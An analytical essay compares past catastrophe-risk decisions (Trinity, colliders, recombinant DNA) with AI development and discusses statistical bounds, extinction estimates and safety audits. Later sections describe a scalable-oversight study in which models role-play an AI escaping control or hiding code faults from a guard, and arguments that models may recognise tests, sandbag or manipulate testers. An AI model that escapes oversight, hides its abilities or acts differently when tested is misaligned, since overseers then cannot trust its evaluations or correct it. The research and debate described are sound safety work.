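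Thomas imagines a Martian whose planet is safe and who has studied the same records. She could have found the Earth dead, so no selection effect applies to her, and she will infer from the Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same information has no evident reason to conclude otherwise. This is persuasive, though Thomas concedes that the full argument depends on disputed views about how people should reason about their own place in the world.

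Thomas reworked Tegmark and Bostrom's model to include the fact that the vacuum has lasted 13.7 billion years, which raised the 95 per cent limit on τ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. If Thomas is right, the collider bound was slightly too pessimistic.

For a single experiment, the dispute hardly matters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a test is perfectly safe and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If the test goes ahead without catastrophe, the probability that it was safe rises from 50 per cent to 50.025 per cent on Thomas's view and stays at 50 per cent on the opposing view.

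### How little a few safe outcomes prove

Doctors have a simple way to calculate how high a risk could still be when no harm has occurred. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, one can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting new keyhole operations with no deaths. The same rule gave the limit for the 1,000 pumps that never burst. The approximation works for more than about 30 cases, and for fewer the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

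| Harmless outcomes in a row | Highest risk per attempt that the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |

Trinity, RHIC, the LHC and recombinant DNA research all proceeded without global catastrophe. As four trials of "frightening experiments", they are compatible with a risk as high as about one in two each time. Showing that the risk was within the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton would take a million such trials without a catastrophe.

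Eypasch found that some published surgical series could not rule out the loss of a limb or a life in 12 per cent of operations, and called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such study. Surgeons can reduce that uncertainty by recording the outcomes of more operations. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that researchers can first test a drug on a limited group of people, but that no such limited trial is possible for an experiment that could destroy the planet.

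The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, and these four were not. A bomb's failure to ignite the air is not evidence about the risk from strangelets. The same objection applies to citing past false alarms as evidence about a different technology, such as AI.

The rule of three also ignores everything else people know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule allows a risk of up to 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known rate for the old dye. But a radiologist who initially expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one would get a limit of only 0.11 per cent. Winkler and colleagues also tried several standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge, and these gave limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8 per cent, so when nothing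 has gone wrong yet, the answer depends mostly on what people believed at the start.

Bethe could rely on the conservation of energy, so he did not need a million harmless explosions to judge the risk. But someone who faces a new kind of danger, without a well-tested theory or a similar case, will learn very little from a few safe outcomes.

### Where the real reassurance came from

People learned about the three dangers from very different kinds of evidence. Atmospheric ignition is the clearest case. The test in New Mexico showed only that one bomb of about 20 kilotons had not ignited the air. Calculations, together with measurements of colliding nitrogen nuclei, proved that no bomb could, and this evidence would have been just as convincing without the test.

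People learned a great deal from experience with recombinant DNA. The accidents that most worried biologists would have made people ill without killing everyone, so survivors would have noticed them, and no observer selection effect hid the failures. Laboratories ran recombinant DNA experiments many thousands of times, and the NIH tested some of the worst feared outcomes in mice.

Even so, a clean record under strict rules might mean either that the organisms were harmless or that the rules worked. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) credits the biosecurity measures that followed Asilomar with making it possible to use the technology safely. Pollack is the biologist who had telephoned Berg. The better evidence that most of the organisms were harmless in themselves is that no epidemic followed after the NIH relaxed its rules. However, a very slight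 rise in a common cancer could have gone unnoticed.

The colliders' safe running taught people much less about the danger. The LHC had delivered 54 million billion proton collisions to each of its two main detectors by the time it closed for its upgrade, according to CERN. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays had already caused nearly 300,000 times as many collisions on Earth with at least the same energy. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) puts the number of natural collisions at twice that estimate.

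Suppose the next machine makes exactly as many collisions as the LHC did. The LHC's entire run then counts as one harmless trial, which on its own leaves open a chance of disaster as high as 95 per cent. Counting only those on Earth, natural collisions amount to nearly 300,000 such trials. If they are a fair substitute for the machine's collisions, the rule of three lowers the limit to about 1 in 100,000.

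Cosmic-ray collisions may not be a fair substitute for slow-moving particles, so the LHC's own record adds some evidence here, because it would have made such particles directly. But the Earth's survival until 2026 is a poor test for black holes, since some of those that Giddings and Mangano considered would grow too slowly for people to have noticed yet. The survival of white dwarfs is still the reason to think that the LHC made no such black holes.

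### Small risks taken many times

A risk that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable if taken repeatedly. If each decision carries an independent risk *r* of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across *n* decisions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Risk accepted each time | Chance of catastrophe over 100 decisions | Over 10,000 | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
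| 3 in a million | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

Adding up the risks of separate decisions makes sense only if each decision brings a new chance of disaster. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since Trinity. If each had carried its own risk of three in a million, the total would have been about 0.6 per cent. But a given bomb design either could ignite the atmosphere or could not, so after the first test only a larger bomb or a new design could have raised the question again. If dangerous strangelets could exist, however, every additional collision would have brought a new chance of disaster.

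People who expect to face many such decisions can first set a limit on the total risk, then divide it among the experiments. If they would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over a century and expect 10,000 risky experiments in that time, the average risk per experiment can be at most 1 in 10 million. That is 30 times stricter than Compton's supposed limit. Upper bounds on the risk of individual experiments add up in the same way.

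Nobody in these cases is known to have worked from such a total. Compton's limit, if he set one, was for a single project. Dar and colleagues calculated their main bound for ten years of gold collisions at RHIC, which ran for more than 25 years. WSHU (2026) reports that RHIC made over 300 trillion collisions, but many of those were between protons or other light nuclei and do not count towards that bound. CERN plans to restart the LHC in 2030 with up to ten times the collision rate of its original design.

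## The precedents as a standard that AI developers fail

Some critics of artificial intelligence say AI companies should meet the standard set by the Trinity test, despite the test's secrecy. Capable physicists on the Manhattan Project at least calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and found a physical reason why it could not. Anthropic, a leading AI company, continues to build AI even though its head of alignment science puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

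The fear is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Such a system might pursue goals of its own and resist attempts to shut it down. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals people would want them to have, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had earlier used the Earth's age to set an upper limit on the risk from colliders, proposed that companies calculate the probability of humans losing control of a superintelligent AI before they release one. He called this probability the Compton constant. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him saying it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the will to set worldwide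 safety rules.

Tegmark and three of his students at MIT had made a first attempt at the measurement in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They studied a plan for controlling AI systems smarter than people, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. To see how often such checks succeed, they had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to thwart a "Houdini". In one game, Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard has to spot it. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, and a third model decides whether it got out. The other two are a debate in front of a judge and Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer.

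The group rated the models much as chess federations rate players. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one in eleven. A chain of checks works only if every Guard in it wins, so the group multiplied the chances of winning each step and looked for the number of steps that gave the chain its best chance of success. When the final AI was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, that chance was 9.4 per cent in the escape game, 10.0 per cent with the faulty programs, 13.5 per cent in Mafia and 51.7 per cent in the debate.

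Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The figure seems to come from the two games with the lowest success rates. The debate game would have given 48 per cent, although a judge who guessed would do about as well.

The 90 per cent figure depends on two assumptions, so it is not a forecast. It assumes a gap of 400 points, and would change with the size of the gap. It also assumes an AI that is trying to beat its overseers, because the experimenters told Houdini to do so, and it does not estimate how likely a real system is to try. In the games with faulty programs, even the strongest Houdinis did little better than break even against the weakest Guards, so the 10 per cent success rate presumably comes from extending the fitted trend to stronger systems. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing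 an escape is very different from escaping, and they present their method as a way to estimate the Compton constant once someone has tried it in more realistic settings.

The name "Compton constant" gives Compton too much credit. Tegmark is asking AI companies to calculate a probability, and as far as anyone knows, the Trinity physicists never calculated one. They did produce an argument about energy that any trained physicist could check. The comparison with AI is fairer on that point, because no company has a comparable argument for why a superintelligence would stay under human control.

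### The odds that researchers gave in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he warned in the post of coming systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power.

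According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone, which is close to Ord's objection to the Manhattan Project.

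Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied in public that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but the endorsement from important staff still at Anthropic was new, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

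Others have given similar odds. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk at up to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. These are personal judgements, and they vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton calling 10 per cent over 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, but also saying he actually thinks the risk is above 50 per cent.

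In the researchers' defence, Axios explains that inside a laboratory "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. That is probably accurate, and as with the trick die, the number measures how unsure someone is about a fact that nobody can yet check. But a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is still serious when it reflects uncertainty. If Bethe had been unsure enough to put the chance of the air burning at 10 per cent, hardly anyone would now defend the test.

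Hubinger's figure also concerns systems that do not exist yet. He had judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written as evhub (2025), and explained there why he still worried about later ones. So he can think without contradiction that today's models are fairly safe and that the industry is heading somewhere very dangerous.

### Dividing by three in a million

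Critics can divide these odds by the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. The result depends on which version of the limit they use, because people keep misreporting it.

| Compton's figure | Where it appears | 10 per cent is higher by a factor of | 20 per cent is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | Engels and colleagues | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 3 in a million | Buck's article | 33,000 | 67,000 |
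| 1 in 3 million | The Guardian | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Dividing a risk estimate by a limit is reasonable in principle, much like comparing a lorry's weight with the limit on a bridge. It can show whether a person's views are consistent. Anyone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and thinks that Compton's reported limit was about right, has to conclude that the risk is far too high.

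The true chance of atmospheric ignition was zero, so the ratio can't show that AI is 33,000 times as dangerous as the Trinity test. It also doesn't show that AI researchers accept 33,000 times as much risk as Compton did. Hubinger said how large he thinks the danger is, and he may stay at Anthropic because he believes that leaving would make it worse.

Compton's limit, if he set one, also applied to a single project, while the 10 per cent chance over a decade covers everything that companies and governments do with AI. Any one company could fairly say that its own work adds only part of that risk, but the part would have to be less than one 33,000th of the total to come within Compton's limit. Even if the 10 per cent estimate were a thousand times too high, the actual risk would be 33 times the limit.

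Critics can also leave out Compton's number and compare what the experts believed. Bethe thought ignition impossible, and no known statement by Teller puts the risk near one in ten. Fermi did mention 10 per cent, but probably as a joke. Hubinger meant his figure seriously, and assessing the danger from AI is his job. This is probably the strongest version of the argument, because it doesn't depend on trusting Buck.

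### Häggström's taxi driver

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a fuller ethical case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and nobody had a reliable figure for the risk. The driver also asked the passenger first, whereas Altman had not asked the people at risk.

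Häggström treats Trinity as the one striking predecessor. He quotes the end of LA-602, which calls further work "highly desirable", and notes that the project went ahead anyway. He finds an "eerily similar" passage in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and added that further research was needed, but OpenAI still released the model.

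But LA-602 dates from August 1946, so nobody could have ignored its last sentence in July 1945. This removes Häggström's evidence that the leaders went ahead despite a written warning, though Konopinski and Teller's unpublished 1943 paper may have contained one. Häggström also says that those in charge did not know that ignition was impossible. This is a reasonable description of Compton but a doubtful one of Bethe.

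If anything, the correction makes AI companies look worse. If Bethe and Konopinski had settled the question by 1943, the Trinity test had a sound safety argument, because the bomb was about a million times too weak to ignite the atmosphere. OpenAI also argued that GPT-4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it was right, but nobody could say by what margin.

The rest of Häggström's argument does not depend on Trinity. He holds that before releasing a model, developers must show convincingly that the risk is small, and he judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages. He doesn't think the companies' tests can meet this burden. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will do with a model. A capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testing also requires staff to work with the model, so one that was good at manipulating people could do harm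 before the testing finished. The older cases did not have the problem of hidden abilities, because nitrogen nuclei don't behave differently when they are tested.

Häggström does not say how small a risk would be acceptable, and he declines to state his own Faust parameter, Scott Aaronson's name for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because a 2 per cent risk per release would make human extinction more likely than not after 35 releases.

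On consent, he agrees with Hansson that giving every person a veto would rule out any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. None of the earlier experiments met this standard, though Cambridge came closest. AI companies have at least been more open about the danger than the Manhattan Project was. Altman said publicly in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us," but the public did not consent to that risk by hearing about it.

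### What an outside check found

AI companies do publish safety arguments, and outsiders have begun to check them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the company's overall rating of the danger from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

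METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

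Trinity had no outside check of this kind, and METR's reviewers were more independent than the CERN employees who wrote most of the LHC's safety report. However, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not veto publication or remove anything.

Jurkovic and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion than the collider reviews did. Ellis and colleagues argued that the LHC could not cause a disaster however long it ran. Jurkovic and colleagues found that the models of July 2026 were probably too weak to cause one, a reason that stops applying as models improve. The formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg includes both the chance that a safety argument is wrong and the chance of catastrophe if it is. Jurkovic and colleagues had little confidence in their safety argument and relied on the second chance being low, but stronger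 models raise it. Anthropic's "low" and Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" can therefore both be right, since Anthropic was describing the models of summer 2026 and Hubinger the next ten years.

In November METR examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had much greater access this time, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment,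 but the public still cannot read the evidence, like someone who has heard of Konopinski and Teller's 1943 paper but has no access to it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet good enough to support the audits being discussed. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and training may have only taught models to score well on the available tests. Companies also rarely make claims that an auditor could prove false. Kent was able to correct the first RHIC review because it contained numbers and assumptions that he could work through himself, which is much harder to do with an estimate such as "somewhat likely".

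### Amodei's reply and his proposals

Amodei has answered some of this criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk depends on how carefully people build the systems, and that they can make it very small with the right choices.

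The objection to dividing anything by Compton's figure is fair, because nothing Compton did could change whether the atmosphere could ignite, whereas a developer can hold back a model that looks dangerous. But a company can estimate the risk that remains given the precautions it expects to take, and Hubinger gave his figure while saying that Anthropic was trying its best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

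Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A speed limit would keep AI systems from improving their successors unchecked, perhaps by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the law. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

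Such a law would be stricter than anything the physicists faced. Its nearest precedent is the Cambridge ordinance. But Amodei's plan is only an outline, and the steps Anthropic has taken so far, including admitting outside evaluators, are voluntary. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

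Some critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In October, Amodei defended the company's record in a reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for a Californian safety law and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. He also argued that a company at the front of the race has far more influence over its rivals' safety practices.

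Calvin's own list included Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was low. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility, and wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On the burden of proof, that is closer to the rule in Buck's article than to the one in Compton's memoir, because the work continues until someone shows that it is too dangerous. Unlike Amodei's statement, Buck's version named the probability at which Compton would have stopped.

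## The precedents as a defence of AI development, and the claim that they do not transfer

Defenders of AI development use the past in two ways. Some argue that developers may carry on because people feared catastrophe before and it did not happen. Others argue that AI is so unlike a bomb test or a collider that the earlier decisions cannot be used to condemn or excuse it. These arguments are inconsistent with each other, because if the earlier cases have no bearing on AI, the fact that the New Mexico bomb test did not cause the feared catastrophe is no reassurance about AI.

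### Fears that came to nothing

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution or the exhaustion of raw materials to end civilisation, and many people now expect AI to do so. So far, in the magazine's words, "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) made the same complaint, calling AI "more woe" from the people who had warned about nuclear war, the ozone layer and the climate. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser included Trinity in a similar list (Gleiser, 2015), though he was not writing about AI.

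False alarms also do harm. In Project Syndicate, Tony Rothman complained that lawsuits against the LHC had cost millions of dollars and that talk of doomsday drew attention away from real dangers, such as poorly secured nuclear power plants. These harms are a good reason to check an alarm before spreading it, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular alarm is false.

The lists also mix different kinds of failed prediction. The ozone layer survived partly because governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying it, so the people who raised that alarm were right. Baldwin was wrong about the fate of civilisation, but the bombing of London, Dresden and Tokyo showed that he was largely right about bombers. Confident reassurances have failed too. *Don't Worry*, a post on Anders Sandberg's blog, recalls that people once gave reasons why a nuclear chain reaction could not happen.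 Those reasons failed because physicists found a new fuel, plutonium, and materials that slow neutrons down.

Palladium concedes that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the trend. The physicists did this in 1942, when Bethe checked the calculation instead of telling Teller that earlier fears had been unfounded.

### What a clean record predicts

The false-alarm argument can be tested as forecasters often begin a forecast, by counting how often the feared result followed in a reference class, a set of similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such classes to estimate the risk that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. His overall estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes.

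| Reference class | Chance of extinction over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and germ warfare | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Other species after a more capable species arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

People who cite past false alarms are relying on the class of threatening inventions. None has caused extinction, but the record is short. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for cases where nothing has yet gone wrong, which gives the chance for the next invention as

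1 / (2 + 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of harmless ones so far. One of his estimates, 5 per cent, corresponds to nine categories of invention. Even if the true rate were 40 per cent, there would still be a 1 per cent chance of nine harmless results in a row. He thinks the formula overstates the danger, because it starts at 50 per cent and ignores everything else people know. Even so, a defender of AI who relies on the clean record alone gets a risk of about 4 per cent, which is hardly reassuring.

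The starting figure in the bottom row depends heavily on the choice of class. About half of all species of very large animals, and 67 per cent of their genera (broader groups of related species), died out after humans arrived. If superhuman AI is like the arrival of humans, the starting figure is at least 50 per cent. If it is like the arrival of any great ape, the figure falls to about 6 per cent, because there are eight such species and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. If it is like the arrival of any primate, the figure is about 0.1 per cent.

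Freitas-Groff gave this class the most weight, although animals may die out for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. He offered the figures as a starting point and admitted that they involve many judgement calls. Most of the classes give less than even odds, which is evidence against the view that extinction is nearly certain but not much evidence against Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent.

### Aaronson's price for knowledge

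Another defence is that AI may be dangerous, but people have always taken risks for the sake of progress. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, made this case in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until chatbots did at least 0.001 per cent of the harm that people accept from "cars, power saws, and toasters".

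Cars kill people in separate accidents, and the survivors can redesign the cars. Accepting those deaths doesn't commit anyone to accepting a chance of killing everyone. But some chance of that is unavoidable, as Calogero said of breathing, and even Häggström would not object to a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström and Aaronson therefore disagree about how large a risk people may take.

Aaronson defined the Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and it is nearly 7,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

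Häggström says Aaronson's reason is the hope that AI will save people from other threats. In Aaronson's post, however, that hope is separate from the Faust parameter. Aaronson lists climate change, war and the decline of liberal democracy, asks whether AI can help, and answers, "I don't know, but I do want to see what happens when it's tried." Reducing other dangers is a better reason than curiosity for risking other people's lives, and defenders of the colliders could not give it. Suppose humanity faced a 5 per cent chance of extinction from other causes, and AI would cut this to 2 per cent but add 2 per cent of its own. Building AI would then lower the total risk from 5 per cent to about 4. Aaronson does not try to show that AI would remove more risk than it adds, which this argument requires.

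Aaronson also argued that stopping a technology can do harm. Activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they forced countries to burn more coal, oil and gas, and so helped cause today's climate crisis. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks a ban is harmless, though people could survive the activists' mistake.

Häggström replies to the 2 per cent figure by warning that the risk recurs with every release, including those of rival companies. To keep the total risk over 35 releases within 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. Aaronson gave his figure as the total risk he would accept, so the objection applies to anyone who would accept that much again for every model. The objection also assumes that each release brings a new risk, which is plausible for a much stronger model but not for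 a minor update.

A person's Faust parameter makes AI acceptable to them only if they think the actual risk is lower. An early commenter on Aaronson's post told him that he could not reasonably put the chance of doom below 30 per cent. If that is right, his own limit is a reason to stop.

### Rivals who would build it anyway

Häggström quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes Oppenheimer's remark that people find deep things in science because it is possible to find them. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, one company's refusal changes little. Amodei adds that refusing could leave the technology to authoritarian governments. The Manhattan Project began with a similar fear of a German bomb, but that fear no longer applied by the time of the test.

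Häggström answers that explaining the companies' behaviour does not excuse it. He compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, even though all of them would do better if they all cooperated. He also thinks that people who say "but China" overlook that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener on destroying the world than American leaders are. That is true, but Chinese leaders might think the risk is smaller than he does, and each side would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

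Whether joining a race to build a dangerous technology makes the world safer depends on what the other companies do. Suppose a careless company has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk halves. If both build the technology and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe rises to 28 per cent. The careful company can therefore justify joining only if it displaces its rival or makes the rival more careful, which is why Amodei stresses Anthropic's influence on other companies.

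People who say an AI race is inevitable may be helping to cause it, and the industry's history suggests that new entrants have often added to the race. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. In March 2023 Aaronson reported that his friends in the Bay Area accused OpenAI of baiting Google into a race that "we were all trying to avoid".

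The danger from AI, unlike that of atmospheric ignition, depends partly on who builds it and how carefully. A rival's plans to build AI are therefore a weaker excuse for building it than a rival's plans to build an atomic bomb would have been in 1945.

### Differences between AI and the older cases

The physicists' example suggests a rule that experts should work out whether the catastrophe can happen, and the project should go ahead if they find that it can't. People who think the cases don't transfer point to several differences between them and AI, some of which make this rule too strict for AI and others too lenient.

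**No established theory gives a probability of catastrophe from AI.** AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that physicists understood the relevant physics well enough for "a decent shot at evaluating the risk" of ignition. Nobody has equations for what goals a superintelligent system would have. Researchers can still ask what a catastrophe would require, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for the bomb. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a study in which three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, setting aside whether it would try.

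The RAND team started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to wipe out. Their analysis supported this for nuclear war, because even all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, far more than the few thousand needed to revive the species. But the team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of germs that killed nearly everyone, and that AI could help to spread it. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Trinity was too weak to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of about a million, and no such margin exists for AI. The study also covers only methods people have thought of.

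The Trinity physicists had a calculation, but AI developers lack a theory that would let them make a similar one. Citing Trinity as permission to proceed is therefore too lenient. Using it to demand a similar proof before any release would be too strict, because even the developer of a harmless model could not supply one.

Cosmic rays had produced collisions like those in the LHC for billions of years without catastrophe, but there is no natural record of superhuman machines. The nearest substitute is the arrival of humans, after which many large animal species died out. The colliders are therefore too reassuring a precedent for AI. The Trinity test is a closer match on this point, because it also had no natural equivalent.

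**AI has no single moment of ignition.** The Trinity physicists could not have stopped a fire in the air once it had started. AI companies release one model after another, and can monitor each one and sometimes withdraw it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread slowly, partly for safety reasons. Aaronson, comparing AI to an alien, wrote in 2023 that it had not yet drawn a weapon, and that people should hold their fire until they learned more.

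Recombinant DNA is a better guide to this kind of gradual work than Trinity, which is too strict. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, resembles the graded rules of Asilomar. As Häggström describes it, the company rates a model's abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on its own, and the highest of the four ratings determines what the company may do with the model.

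This works only while people can survive and reverse a mistake. A company can shut down a model on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that the public has downloaded. Häggström adds that users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release, and that nobody knows beforehand which model will be the first truly dangerous one, so he would treat the next model as if it were. The precedent of Trinity would not be too strict for the first truly dangerous model.

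**An AI system may behave differently when people test it.** Häggström argues that this makes safety tests circular, because their results are trustworthy only if the model won't deceive its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. He notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities, among the things the company does not yet test for. He calls the procedure "strictly speaking, useless", but that goes too far. A model too weak to recognise a test can't cheat on it, so tests still reveal something about weaker systems, though they become less reliable as models become more dangerous. The older cases are too lenient a guide for AI in this respect, since the mice that swallowed altered bacteria at the NIH could not fake their results.

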